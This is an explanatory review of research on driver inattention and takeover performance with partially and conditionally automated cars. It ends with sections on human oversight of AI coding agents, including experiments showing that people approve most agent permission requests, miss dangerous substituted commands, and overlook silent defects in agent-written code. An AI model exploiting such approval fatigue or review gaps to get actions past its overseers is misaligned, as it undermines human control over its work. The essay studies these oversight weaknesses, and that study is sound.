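A Level 2 car that detects inattention reminds the driver to pay attention, and drivers learn how the reminders work. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot, its Level 2 system, switched on.

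The car monitored attention by sensing whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. If it sensed nothing for long enough, it showed a message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver ignored these, it beeped, and eventually it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Drivers received about 262 initial reminders per 1,000 miles in the first week and 331, or one every three miles, in the fourth. Over the same period, reminders that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did something they disliked. In the seconds around the initial reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between week one and week four, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the car's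 screen rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

Drivers still responded to the reminders as quickly as before, with those whose hands were off the wheel taking an average of 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first and fourth weeks. If the same is true of takeover requests, drivers could keep reacting quickly to alarms while becoming steadily less likely to notice a failure that triggers no alarm. The comparison is loose, because nudging the wheel is much easier than taking over, and some drivers did it with a knee.

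The number of reminders is an imperfect measure of inattention. In about half the cases with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the reminder appeared, but was not turning it enough for the sensor to register. The researchers also coded behaviour only within ten seconds of each reminder, so their figures do not describe whole trips. They had no data on manual driving for comparison.

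The 14 drivers also differed in ways the averages don't show. Autopilot locked drivers out when they ignored the car's warnings for too long. Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. That driver tried to switch Autopilot back on after three of those lockouts, once within two seconds.

### Commuters who did not become more distracted

Drivers tend to use automation on easy stretches of road, where they might have picked up a phone anyway. A study that compares automated driving with the manual driving people choose to do, as the Volvo study does, may therefore overestimate how much automation increases phone use.

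Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, lent each of 30 commuters in Utah one of five Level 2 cars for six to eight weeks. To account for drivers choosing when to use automation, they told them not to use it on one randomly chosen day each week. The researchers could then compare automated driving with the manual driving that people chose on ordinary days, and with manual driving on days when they had no choice. The people who coded the video covered the automation symbols on the screen with tape so that knowing the mode could not influence their ratings.

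In the first comparison, drivers showed more signs of fatigue, fidgeted more and did more secondary tasks, such as texting or using the radio, when they used automation than when they chose to drive manually. In the second comparison, none of these three differences was statistically significant, although drivers still listened to the radio more with automation. Drivers also used the automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks. That supports the idea that easier driving conditions, rather than the automation, explain much of the first result.

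Secondary tasks became more common over the weeks, but also on days without automation. Texting was rare in the first week and much more frequent afterwards in every condition, perhaps because people had stopped thinking about the camera. The paper gives a p-value of 0.031 for whether the total rose differently across the conditions, but its F statistic of 1.18 corresponds to about 0.31, so the published value looks like a misprint. The Volvo and Tesla studies also filmed people in unfamiliar cars, so some of the changes they recorded may also come from drivers getting used to the camera or the car. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate getting used to Autopilot from getting used to the car.

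Among the Utah commuters who received warnings from the car, mostly for not holding the wheel firmly enough, the warnings became more frequent over the weeks. In a questionnaire study of novice Level 2 users that Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite, people reported more secondary activities over time and less discomfort about not monitoring the car closely.

Attention may depend on the road as well as on experience. The AAA Foundation (2023), a US road-safety charity, summarises experimental drives in which people seemed to pay more attention with partial automation than without it. After about six weeks of use, attention under automation had fallen significantly on the simpler roads. Reagan and colleagues describe similar tests in which drivers' workload with automation fell between the first drive and the second, but only on an undemanding motorway. Drivers may become less attentive on quiet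 roads while staying alert on difficult ones, which is sensible only if the hazards are also confined to the difficult roads.

There is reasonable evidence that many drivers pay less attention as they get used to a Level 2 car, and good evidence that some do not. It is less clear than the IIHS headlines suggest how much of the change is due to the automation itself.

### Looking away more and steering better

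Level 3 automation allows drivers to look away from the road, so looking away more each day breaks no rule. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2019), 49 people made the same 30-minute simulated commute in Nottingham on five consecutive days. The car drove itself for about 20 minutes of each trip, and participants brought whatever they thought they would use in such a car. Most used their phones, some read or worked on a laptop, and a few slept.

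On Monday they looked at the road for about a third of the automated period. By Friday it was less than a fifth.

Their steering improved over the same week. On Monday, drivers drifted more than 2 metres to the left of the lane centre within about 3 seconds of taking control, and on average they were still outside their lane after 10 seconds. On Tuesday and Wednesday, they needed about 8 seconds to return to their lane. On Thursday and Friday, they stayed in their lane throughout. They steered most accurately on Thursday, when a staged emergency in bad weather gave them only 10 seconds' notice instead of the usual 60. Large and colleagues suspect that the urgent alarm made people concentrate.

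Drivers who watched the road less took over more smoothly, probably because they had practised. Part of this practice was getting used to the simulator. Its steering would have felt strange on Monday even to someone who had been driving manually the whole time, and there was no manual group to measure this effect. The drivers also had to take over every day. The owner of a Level 3 car who takes over twice on every commute might improve in the same way, but the owner of a more capable car that requires a takeover once a month would become less attentive without getting the practice.

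Having handled the emergency successfully, drivers trusted the system no less than before, and on Friday they rated the technology more acceptable than on any earlier day.

### Why a short study with experts can mislead

When Bazilinskyy and colleagues took driving assessors through Dutch traffic jams, the assessors were free to look away but mostly kept watching, the opposite of what the Nottingham commuters did. One checked his phone briefly, but another said that "hands-off, brain-off" did not work for him.

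The assessors doubted that other drivers would behave like this. One attributed his alertness to his job, and another said ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less often than he did. Assessors are trained to notice what learner drivers miss, and they are unlikely to lose that habit in one afternoon.

The set-up also encouraged the assessors to pay attention. An experimenter sat beside each one and reminded them to describe what they were seeing and thinking, which is hard to do without watching the traffic. The sessions averaged 73 minutes, with a takeover request or an unprompted takeover about every four and a half minutes. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that, with so many interruptions, it may take less effort to keep watching the road than to switch repeatedly between it and something else.

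They present the assessors' behaviour as a standard for a driving test, which it suits well, rather than as a forecast of what most people will do. Regular users can view the automation very differently, judging by the title of IIHS's survey of about 600 Cadillac, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla owners, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*. A Dutch driving test also lasts only about half an hour, which is too short for boredom or overconfidence to develop, even if the examiner tested candidates with the automation switched on.

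The participants in the longer studies were novices, who may behave differently from long-term owners. Four to eight weeks is long enough to show that habits change, but Mueller and colleagues do not know whether their drivers' behavior had stabilized by week four. Someone who has used the same system for three years may be more complacent than any of these volunteers, or may have learned exactly where it fails.

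### Takeovers recorded on real roads

The largest set of real takeovers comes from cars at Level 2. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The cars had openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners install themselves. It either drove the car or recorded what the manufacturer's system did. Wang and Zhou excluded unclear cases and those in which the driver simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206 takeovers.

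In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch to manual control than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

This does not mean that taking over made things worse, because when a driver steps in during a worsening situation, the time to collision usually falls a little further before it rises. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres a second, which leaves 6 seconds to a collision. If nobody brakes, 5 seconds will be left a second later. The time to collision starts to rise only when the car slows, relative to the one in front, by more than the square of the closing speed divided by the gap, here 25/30 or about 0.8 m/s². Brakes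 take a moment to reach that, and drivers often press them gently at first. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of these conflicts were over within about 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within 5.

The researchers also reviewed a smaller set of 749 safety-critical cases. In 43% of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. Of those, 40% came within 2 seconds of a collision after the driver had taken over. In about 30%, the vehicle visible on video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or did not match it. Some of these may be the kind of silent failure that test-track experiments stage, although the recordings cannot show which component was at fault.

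These data provide little information about drivers' attention because the published video shows only the road ahead. A driver who took over late may have been looking at a phone or watching the road and waiting. People who install their own driving software are also unlikely to be typical drivers, and the analysis covers only the seconds around each takeover, so it doesn't show how drivers changed over months.

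For Level 3, no comparable public record of everyday takeovers seems to exist. Wang and Zhou compare their data with the main alternatives, none of which includes recordings of individual takeovers in privately used Level 3 cars. The nearest is L3Pilot, a European project that tested automated cars on public roads, but its open data consist of processed indicators rather than records of individual takeovers. Manufacturers have reported takeover times from their own test cars, but the drivers were employees paid to watch the road. It is therefore unknown how quickly and how well private owners respond to a Level 3 takeover request after months of use.

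### What crash records add

Crash investigations cannot fill this gap because, like the Tempe report, they do not show how often inattentive drivers avoid a crash. They do show that the inattention seen in field studies can be fatal. Reagan and colleagues note that federal investigators found driver inattention to be a major factor in several fatal crashes of cars with partial automation. The investigations they cite include one into a car's collision with a lorry near Williston, Florida, in 2016.

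Official crash counts have a similar problem. Under a 2021 NHTSA order, companies must report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems and more advanced automation. To calculate a risk from these reports, researchers would also need to know how far people drove with the automation on and on what kinds of road. They would need to know how long each driver had been using the automation to learn whether the risk grows with experience.

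Insurance data allow a fairer comparison, because they include cars that did not crash. IIHS found that partial automation in BMW and Nissan vehicles provided no safety benefit beyond that of crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. Steady automated driving may prevent some crashes while inattention causes others, or the automation may make little difference either way. The finding is weak evidence about newer systems, since the vehicles had already been on the road for several years.

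### Does driving skill itself decay?

None of the field studies included the tests needed to find out whether automation erodes skill. Researchers would have to test people's manual driving, let some of them use automation for a year or more, and test everyone again when fully alert.

The only direct testimony comes from drivers. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* reports interviews with 103 people whose Teslas had Autopilot and a test version of the more advanced Full Self-Driving software. Some thought their driving skills had declined. Others said that supervising the test version had made them better at taking over, and some felt more aware of their surroundings with Autopilot on. The paper lists an effect if at least five people mentioned it, so the interviews show that some owners believe they have lost skill, but not how many have. Drivers are also poor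 judges of their own decline, because someone who has become worse at spotting hazards will not know which ones they missed.

Any loss of skill may be slow. The Boston drivers still did more than three-fifths of their motorway driving by hand, and motorways account for only about a third of the miles Americans drive. Even someone who used automation for every motorway mile would therefore still do most of their driving themselves. They would keep practising steering, braking and judging junctions, but would lose practice at merging and changing lanes at high speed, which a motorway takeover may require. Systems that also drive in towns could remove much more practice.

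The closest measured case is in aviation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

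If drivers are similar, automation would largely preserve their steering skill but weaken their ability to understand a situation. Most measures of takeover quality would miss this decline because they record how the car moves, not whether the driver foresaw the danger.

But the comparison with drivers is weak. The researchers tested the pilots only once and had no record of how well they navigated before they relied on automation, so some of their weaknesses may predate it. Mind wandering could also be either a cause or an effect of these weaknesses, since a pilot who no longer follows the navigation has less to think about. And a pilot can go for years without navigating by raw instruments, while a driver who uses automation only on motorways has to anticipate other people's behaviour on every trip through town, so drivers should keep their skills better.

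In other respects drivers are worse off than pilots. Airline pilots have thousands of hours of experience, regular simulator checks and a colleague beside them. Most drivers passed one test, perhaps decades ago, and nobody has assessed them since. Bazilinskyy and colleagues leave open whether long reliance on Level 3 automation would wear down skill, but suggest that drivers may need periodic refreshers. They also point out that pilots must master manual flight before learning to manage an advanced autopilot. A new driver whose first car drives itself on motorways may never become good at motorway driving, and a study of how experienced drivers lose their skills would not detect that.

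## What makes takeovers safer?

Most safeguards that researchers have tested are meant to restore the driver's readiness, and most work only if the car issues a takeover request. They attract the driver's attention, allow more time, or keep the driver partly involved while the car drives. Regulators also require the car to stop by itself if nobody responds.

### Better and earlier requests

A driver looking at a phone may not notice an icon on the dashboard, so a takeover request should also include sound or vibration. The evidence for this is fairly good. Sound shortened takeovers by roughly 0.5 to 1.4 seconds in the pooled experiments, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that drivers also respond faster when a visual signal comes with vibration. But a driver can't tell from a louder alarm what is in the next lane, and the alarm can't help if the car has not recognised the hazard.

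When a handover is scheduled, the car can first tell the driver to finish what they are doing, and later to take control. *Exploring the Timing of Disengagement From Nondriving Related Tasks in Scheduled Takeovers* (2024) tested this in a simulator. Drivers who had stopped their task before the takeover request did as well as they did with no task. Those who stopped only after the request took over more slowly, and those who never fully stopped were slower and also drove worse. Drivers often kept thinking about the task after they had stopped looking at it and handling it.

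The drivers chose when to stop the task, so those who stopped early may have been more careful people. Still, they had already looked away from the task more often and for longer after the first warning, which suggests that a car could use eye tracking to identify the other drivers and prompt them again.

A car can also show how much automated driving is left. In *Bringing the Driver Back In-The-Loop*, Marx, Ebinger and colleagues gave 41 people in a simulator 15 seconds' notice to take over before reaching a stationary vehicle, and repeated this several times. The display showed the time left until automation ended, the time available for the takeover, both, or neither. Participants found the combined display very useful. They also watched the road more during handovers with it than with the other displays, but only after several takeovers. An owner who gets one request a month might take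 a long time to develop this habit.

Drivers who see a countdown may take longer to respond. The delay does no harm before a motorway exit if they use the time to put their phone away and check the mirrors.

### Time budgets adapted to the driver

A fixed time budget gives the same notice to a driver watching the road and one using a laptop. Liang (2026) proposes in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* that the car predict how long the driver will need to take over and add a buffer for the manoeuvre.

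The proposal is based on the Delft simulator experiment, in which drivers did a memory task and then had 7 seconds to take over. Nobody crashed. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and were less satisfied with their performance. The memory task made less difference, with no significant effect on how hard they braked, how sharply they steered or whether they felt they had enough time.

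Drivers did best when 5 to 6 seconds remained after their first input. But because the time budget was always 7 seconds, these were the drivers who took over within about 2 seconds. The experiment can't show whether slower drivers would do equally well if given more time. Testing this would require giving similar drivers different time budgets.

Liang's rule adds 6.35 seconds to a takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. Oddly, this gives a driver who needs 3.1 seconds less total time (8.4 seconds) than one who needs 3 (9.35 seconds). The rule's average error in matching the time drivers said they would have liked was 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds. However, the buffers came from those same stated preferences, and nobody drove with an adaptive budget.

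The car would also have to predict takeover time well. The thesis's best model was wrong by 0.88 seconds on average, and it used drivers' ratings of the task and their own capability. Drivers gave those ratings only after taking over, so a real car could not use them to make the prediction.

Longer notice is not always better, either. Liang cites one experiment in which drivers paid more attention to their other task with 9 seconds' notice than with 7, and another in which heavy traffic made people drive more abruptly whether they had 7 or 10 seconds. A simpler version of the idea may be more useful for now, in which the car could request a takeover a few seconds earlier if a camera detects a phone in the driver's hand. Even this works only for limits the car can foresee, because a sudden emergency leaves no time for earlier notice.

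### Breaks, practice and small tasks

Several researchers recommend splitting long automated periods into shorter ones. There is little evidence that this helps, and each break adds a takeover. If an hour of automation becomes four periods of 15 minutes, the driver takes over four times instead of once, to respond perhaps half a second to a second faster each time. That may be worthwhile if the extra takeovers happen on a quiet road and keep the driver from falling asleep.

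There is better evidence that practice helps. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road studies in which drivers became faster over several rides. *Keeping the driver in the loop through semi-automated or manual lane changes* (Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which four takeover requests during a 13-minute drive made people respond sooner and steer less sharply in a later emergency. But the effect was statistically significant only when the researchers made drivers keep their eyes on the road. Practising the movements may not help much if the driver is looking elsewhere. Drivers could also learn to ignore the alarm if requests are frequent.

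Dillmann and colleagues therefore tried to keep drivers engaged by involving them in lane changes rather than using alarms. In the study, 85 BMW employees made three drives of about 12 minutes each in the company's simulator, with four lane changes per drive and a quiz to play between them. In one drive, the car changed lanes by itself. In another, drivers had to hold the wheel, use the indicator and supervise while the car changed lanes. In the third, they switched the automation off and changed lanes manually. Each drive ended with a takeover request when the car was 4.7 seconds from hitting a braking car.

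| | Car changed lanes | Driver started and supervised the change | Driver changed lanes manually |
|---|---|---|---|
| First braking input | 1.81 s | 1.94 s | 1.66 s |
| Hardest braking | 2.96 s | 2.64 s | 2.49 s |
| Variation in steering wheel angle | 14.1° | 9.7° | 10.0° |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.36 s | 2.44 s | 2.64 s |
| Share of time looking at the quiz | 62% | 56% | 55% |
| Satisfaction (−2 to +2) | 1.26 | 0.82 | 0.48 |

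Drivers who had taken part in the lane changes reached their hardest braking sooner and steered more smoothly. But they did not get their hands on the wheel significantly faster, and those who had supervised lane changes were the slowest to start braking. The researchers suspect these drivers were unsure whether the car would also help in the emergency, the same uncertainty that delays people in a silent failure.

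The drivers handled the car somewhat better, but their minimum time to collision did not differ significantly. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.87, but its F statistic corresponds to about 0.20.) They had practised the same emergency beforehand, and they still spent more than half their time looking at the quiz. The study doesn't show whether merely approving a lane change would help, because drivers always had to do more than that.

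### Monitoring the driver

A camera can tell whether the driver's eyes are closed or have been off the road for too long. Unlike the other safeguards, it can catch sleep or prolonged distraction before the automation makes a mistake, and it might have done so in Tempe.

Driver monitoring is better at detecting where someone is looking than what they understand. On the Swedish test track, a gaze monitor would have classed nearly all the drivers who hit the obstacle as attentive in the last seconds before they reached it. When drivers have to notice a failure unprompted, independent emergency braking probably protects them better than another reminder, provided it detects the obstacle.

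### When the driver does not respond

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for Automated Lane Keeping Systems. These systems may operate at up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver does nothing, events follow this order:

| Time after the demand starts | What the car must do |
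|---|---|
| 0 s | Keep driving, and stop showing films or other entertainment on its own screens |
| By 4 s | Escalate the demand |
| 10 s or later | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre with the hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |
| At a standstill | Switch the automation off and leave the hazard lights on |

The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. After a complete stop, they have to restart the car before they can use the automation again.

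Regulation 157 allows the car to begin the manoeuvre at once if the automation or the vehicle has a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes. If a collision is imminent and the car can't avoid it by braking at less than 5 m/s², it must perform a separate emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary, whether or not it has asked the driver to take over. Many takeover experiments required the driver to prevent the crash, but the regulation requires the car to do this, so the ten seconds are not meant as time for the driver to avoid a broken-down car.

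For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the takeover demand must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². If it keeps its speed for those ten seconds before braking, the demand must come at least about 520 metres in advance.

The car also has to monitor the driver throughout. It must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. The demand can come up to 45 seconds after the driver last showed enough signs of availability. The driver must also stay in the seat with the belt fastened.

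A driver can pass all these checks while absorbed in a film, which Level 3 automation allows drivers to watch. The rule about screens is sensible, but it doesn't cover phones or magazines, which slow takeovers the most.

### Is ten seconds enough?

Ten seconds is long enough for most awake drivers to take the wheel, but not for everyone to understand the traffic.

| Driver | What experiments found |
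|---|---|
| Playing a game on a handheld phone | 4.6 to 5.3 s on average to take over |
| The slowest magazine reader | 24.4 s to take over |
| Tired, with nothing to do | 12 to 15 s before 90% had checked the mirror and speedometer |
| Starting with no picture of the traffic | About 12 s to judge cars' positions, 20 s or more to judge their speeds |
| Just woken | 15 s was too short and 60 s probably enough |

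These figures measure different things, and the magazine reader had no instruction to hurry.

A slow driver is less of a problem than the table suggests, because the car keeps driving for ten seconds and then slows down, so someone who needs 15 seconds can take over during the braking. The rule gives less protection to a driver who grabs the wheel after 3 seconds without knowing what is going on. Holding the wheel ends the automation only if the car confirms that the driver is looking towards the road or mirrors, but the driver can also switch it off with a button, or by steering or braking with a hand on the wheel. In all of these cases, the system doesn't check whether the driver knows how fast the car behind is approaching.

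In the sleep experiments, people could nap for 20 minutes or more, but the availability checks should prevent naps that long. If the sensors work, a driver who falls asleep is more likely to have dozed for less than a minute. It is less clear how long such a driver needs to take back control, and the driver could stay asleep if the sensors wrongly detect wakefulness.

Stopping is also risky, because a car standing in a motorway lane can cause a crash even with its hazard lights on. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, so they can try to reach the hard shoulder. Slower systems may stop in their lane, but in a jam the surrounding traffic is at least slow too.

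The regulation forbids the car from switching automatically to Level 2 steering or cruise control after a takeover, so that the driver doesn't think the car is still doing part of the driving. Emergency braking stays on.

### The rules and the market in late 2026

Later amendments seem to have kept the ten-second rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) summarises an adopted change about restarting the system and changing lanes, and mentions no change to the transition period.

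A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers will have to use audits, tests and structured evidence to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and then monitor it on the road, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).

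The rules come in two legal forms, and neither had changed the law everywhere by early December. The first is a UN regulation under which authorities approve vehicles before sale. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives participating countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The second is a global technical regulation, which each country has to bring into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country may adopt all or part of it, or give written notice that it cannot. China's own regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed requirements, according to a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs.

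For takeovers, the main change is that the new UN rules cover both systems that need a person as fallback and systems that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle-security company, says that a system that needs a person must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary written before the rules were adopted, also lists safe fallback strategies and safeguards against foreseeable misuse. A readiness check fits the evidence better than a fixed number of seconds would, but its value depends on what counts as ready, because a test for eyes on the road would be easy to pass.

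Few people can buy a Level 3 car. Mercedes-Benz, whose system gives drivers ten seconds to take over, left it out of the revised S-Class in early 2026. Other carmakers, such as BYD, are still testing theirs.

Manufacturers have paused Level 3 mainly for commercial reasons such as weak demand, so the pauses are not evidence that customers took over badly. They may still affect safety, because some manufacturers are selling more capable Level 2 systems instead. Drivers using one of these, the new Mercedes system for city streets, may have little to do for long stretches, and better takeover requests will not help them notice a failure that triggers no request.

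### Cars that do not need a driver to take over

A Level 4 car doesn't rely on a driver to take over because it acts as its own fallback. If a driverless taxi can't continue, it slows down and stops, and it may send a remote employee a request for advice. For example, the employee might look through the car's cameras and confirm that it can pass a parked lorry, while the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers over a data link, and any delay in the connection adds to their reaction time.

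Having an employee handle takeovers instead of a passenger removes the hardest parts of the task. The car has already stopped or can wait safely, so the employee can take half a minute to study the scene. Nobody has to put down a phone and avoid a crash within seven seconds. Passengers can sleep, and they don't need driving skill.

The remote employee still has to understand a situation they have only just joined. They may see less than a driver in the car would, and they cannot feel the road or hear everything around the car. If most requests are trivial, the employee may also start approving the car's suggestions without looking closely.

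Staffing is a further problem because many cars may need help at once. Suppose one employee covers 20 cars, each car requests help once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The employee is busy for an average of only 5 minutes an hour. But if all 20 cars request help at the same moment, the last one waits nine and a half minutes for its answer to begin. A similar surge occurred in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action. Waymo's taxis can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm. The company said a surge in these requests delayed answers and added to congestion.

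The car has to be able to wait somewhere safe until it gets a response. A stop that is harmless in a side street can block an ambulance at a junction or cause a collision on a motorway.

Remote advice also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. The Waymo taxis that drove into a freeway construction closure in California had no driver, so a slow takeover doesn't explain the error. A car that misreads a closed lane as open may never request help, and an employee who waits for requests will not see the mistake. The company could have staff watch every car continuously, but their job would then be much like that of the safety driver in Tempe.

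## What does this imply for rare human interventions in AI-run processes?

A chemical plant or power station still needs operators after a computer takes over the controls. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that these operators are left with whatever tasks the designers did not know how to automate, which are often rare and difficult.

Operators then face the difficult cases with less practice. A skilled operator adjusts a process with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching screens may perform like a beginner when a fault demands more skill than usual. Operators also know less about the current state of the process. Those who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly can't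 do that.

Checking the computer's decisions is hard too. A company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that they are right. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. People who supervise AI are often in this position.

Bainbridge argued from examples and other people's experiments, and did not test her whole account. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

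### Does the argument from driving hold?

The driving research suggests an argument that people who rarely intervene in AI-run processes will do so late and badly. People who rarely have to intervene check less, and when something goes wrong they need time to understand it. Longer periods of automation make this worse, and people lose skill over years without practice. The evidence is stronger for some of these premises than for others.

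The evidence that people check less is fairly good, although some drivers stayed attentive for weeks. Something similar happens with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by running code or using other tools. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Many had divided the work into small pieces that they could review afterwards, so they were not necessarily being complacent.

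The best-supported claim is that people need time to understand a situation, and there is no obvious reason why software or accounts would be easier to understand than traffic.

The evidence on longer automated periods is weaker, and we can infer little from it about other work. Drivers took over slightly more slowly after long automated drives, probably in part because they were drowsy or absorbed in a film. Someone whose AI agent runs for six hours can do other work meanwhile and need not become drowsy, but they will have six hours of the agent's work to review.

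Driving research can't support the premise about lost skill, because the closest study tested airline pilots rather than drivers.

Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would not follow for all AI-run work, because a person's delay in understanding the situation does harm only if the process can't wait.

### How AI-run work differs from driving

| | Driving | AI-run work |
|---|---|---|
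| Time available | Usually seconds | From a fraction of a second for a trade to days for a loan |
| Pausing and undoing | The car needs time to stop, and nobody can undo a crash | Often possible, but not after a payment or an email |
| Signs of failure | Often visible to someone who looks | A wrong result may look just like a right one |
| Context to rebuild | The positions and speeds of nearby cars | Sometimes hours of work that nobody watched |
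| Practice by hand | Most drivers still do much of their own driving | Some people stop doing the work, and others never learned it |

Driving studies overstate the problem for a loan decision. Suppose a bank's software flags an application as uncertain and passes it to a loan officer. The officer can spend half an hour on it, ask for another document and consult a colleague. A day's delay usually does the applicant little harm, so it doesn't matter whether the officer takes two seconds or two minutes to open the file.

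But the loan officer has a harder task than the driver if the software confidently refuses someone who would have repaid. A driver who looks up can see a stationary lorry, whereas the officer sees a complete form with a plausible reason for refusal. Since the bank never lends the money, it never finds out that it made a mistake. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants, where automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

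In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify almost a million actions by AI agents, and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. However, an agent may take hundreds of actions in one task. If irreversible actions were spread at random, a task with 200 actions would have an 80% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992^200). In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many tasks would have none and a few would have several.

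People who step into an AI-run process can take much longer to rebuild context than drivers do. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even a small change, such as a different font size, took quite some time because they first had to understand code they had not written. If they asked the agent to make a correction, they had to review everything again in case it had also changed something else. Another developer found it hard to get an agent back on track halfway through a task, so they would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. This wastes time, but a driver heading for a barrier cannot stop and start again.

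Most drivers also get more practice than people who oversee AI-run processes. One developer delivered a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". This developer lacked the skill because they had never learned it, not because they had lost it. Bainbridge predicted this problem in industrial plants, where the people monitoring the first automated systems had once run the process by hand, but later generations would not have that experience.

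### Asking for approval is not enough

In driving experiments, a takeover request helps a great deal. Coding agents can also ask a person before they act, but the evidence that this works is much weaker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent regularly asked permission to run commands, and once in each session the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command.

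Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command did not threaten anything they cared about. They might have been more careful at work. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product. The comparison doesn't show how many safe commands the automated check would have blocked.

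Still, the result is consistent with ordinary use, where people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. A takeover request in a car is fairly rare and nearly always requires the driver to act, whereas a permission request may be the fortieth that afternoon, and the right answer to the previous 39 was probably yes. Anthropic calls the effect of this repetition "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

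Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The lower rate may reflect a loss of readiness during the session, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

People do push back on other kinds of request. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans are probably less frequent than permission requests, and users may care more about them because they determine what the agent will build. Rejecting a plan doesn't always mean the user found a mistake, though, since they may have changed their mind.

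### Checking work that looks finished

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested what people do when nothing warns them of an error. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that passed the checks. One silent defect caused a billing program to ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

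Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They did at least one further check in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of these checks could not have revealed the defect, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work without telling it what to look for. Similarly, some drivers on the Swedish test track hit the obstacle even though they kept their eyes on it.

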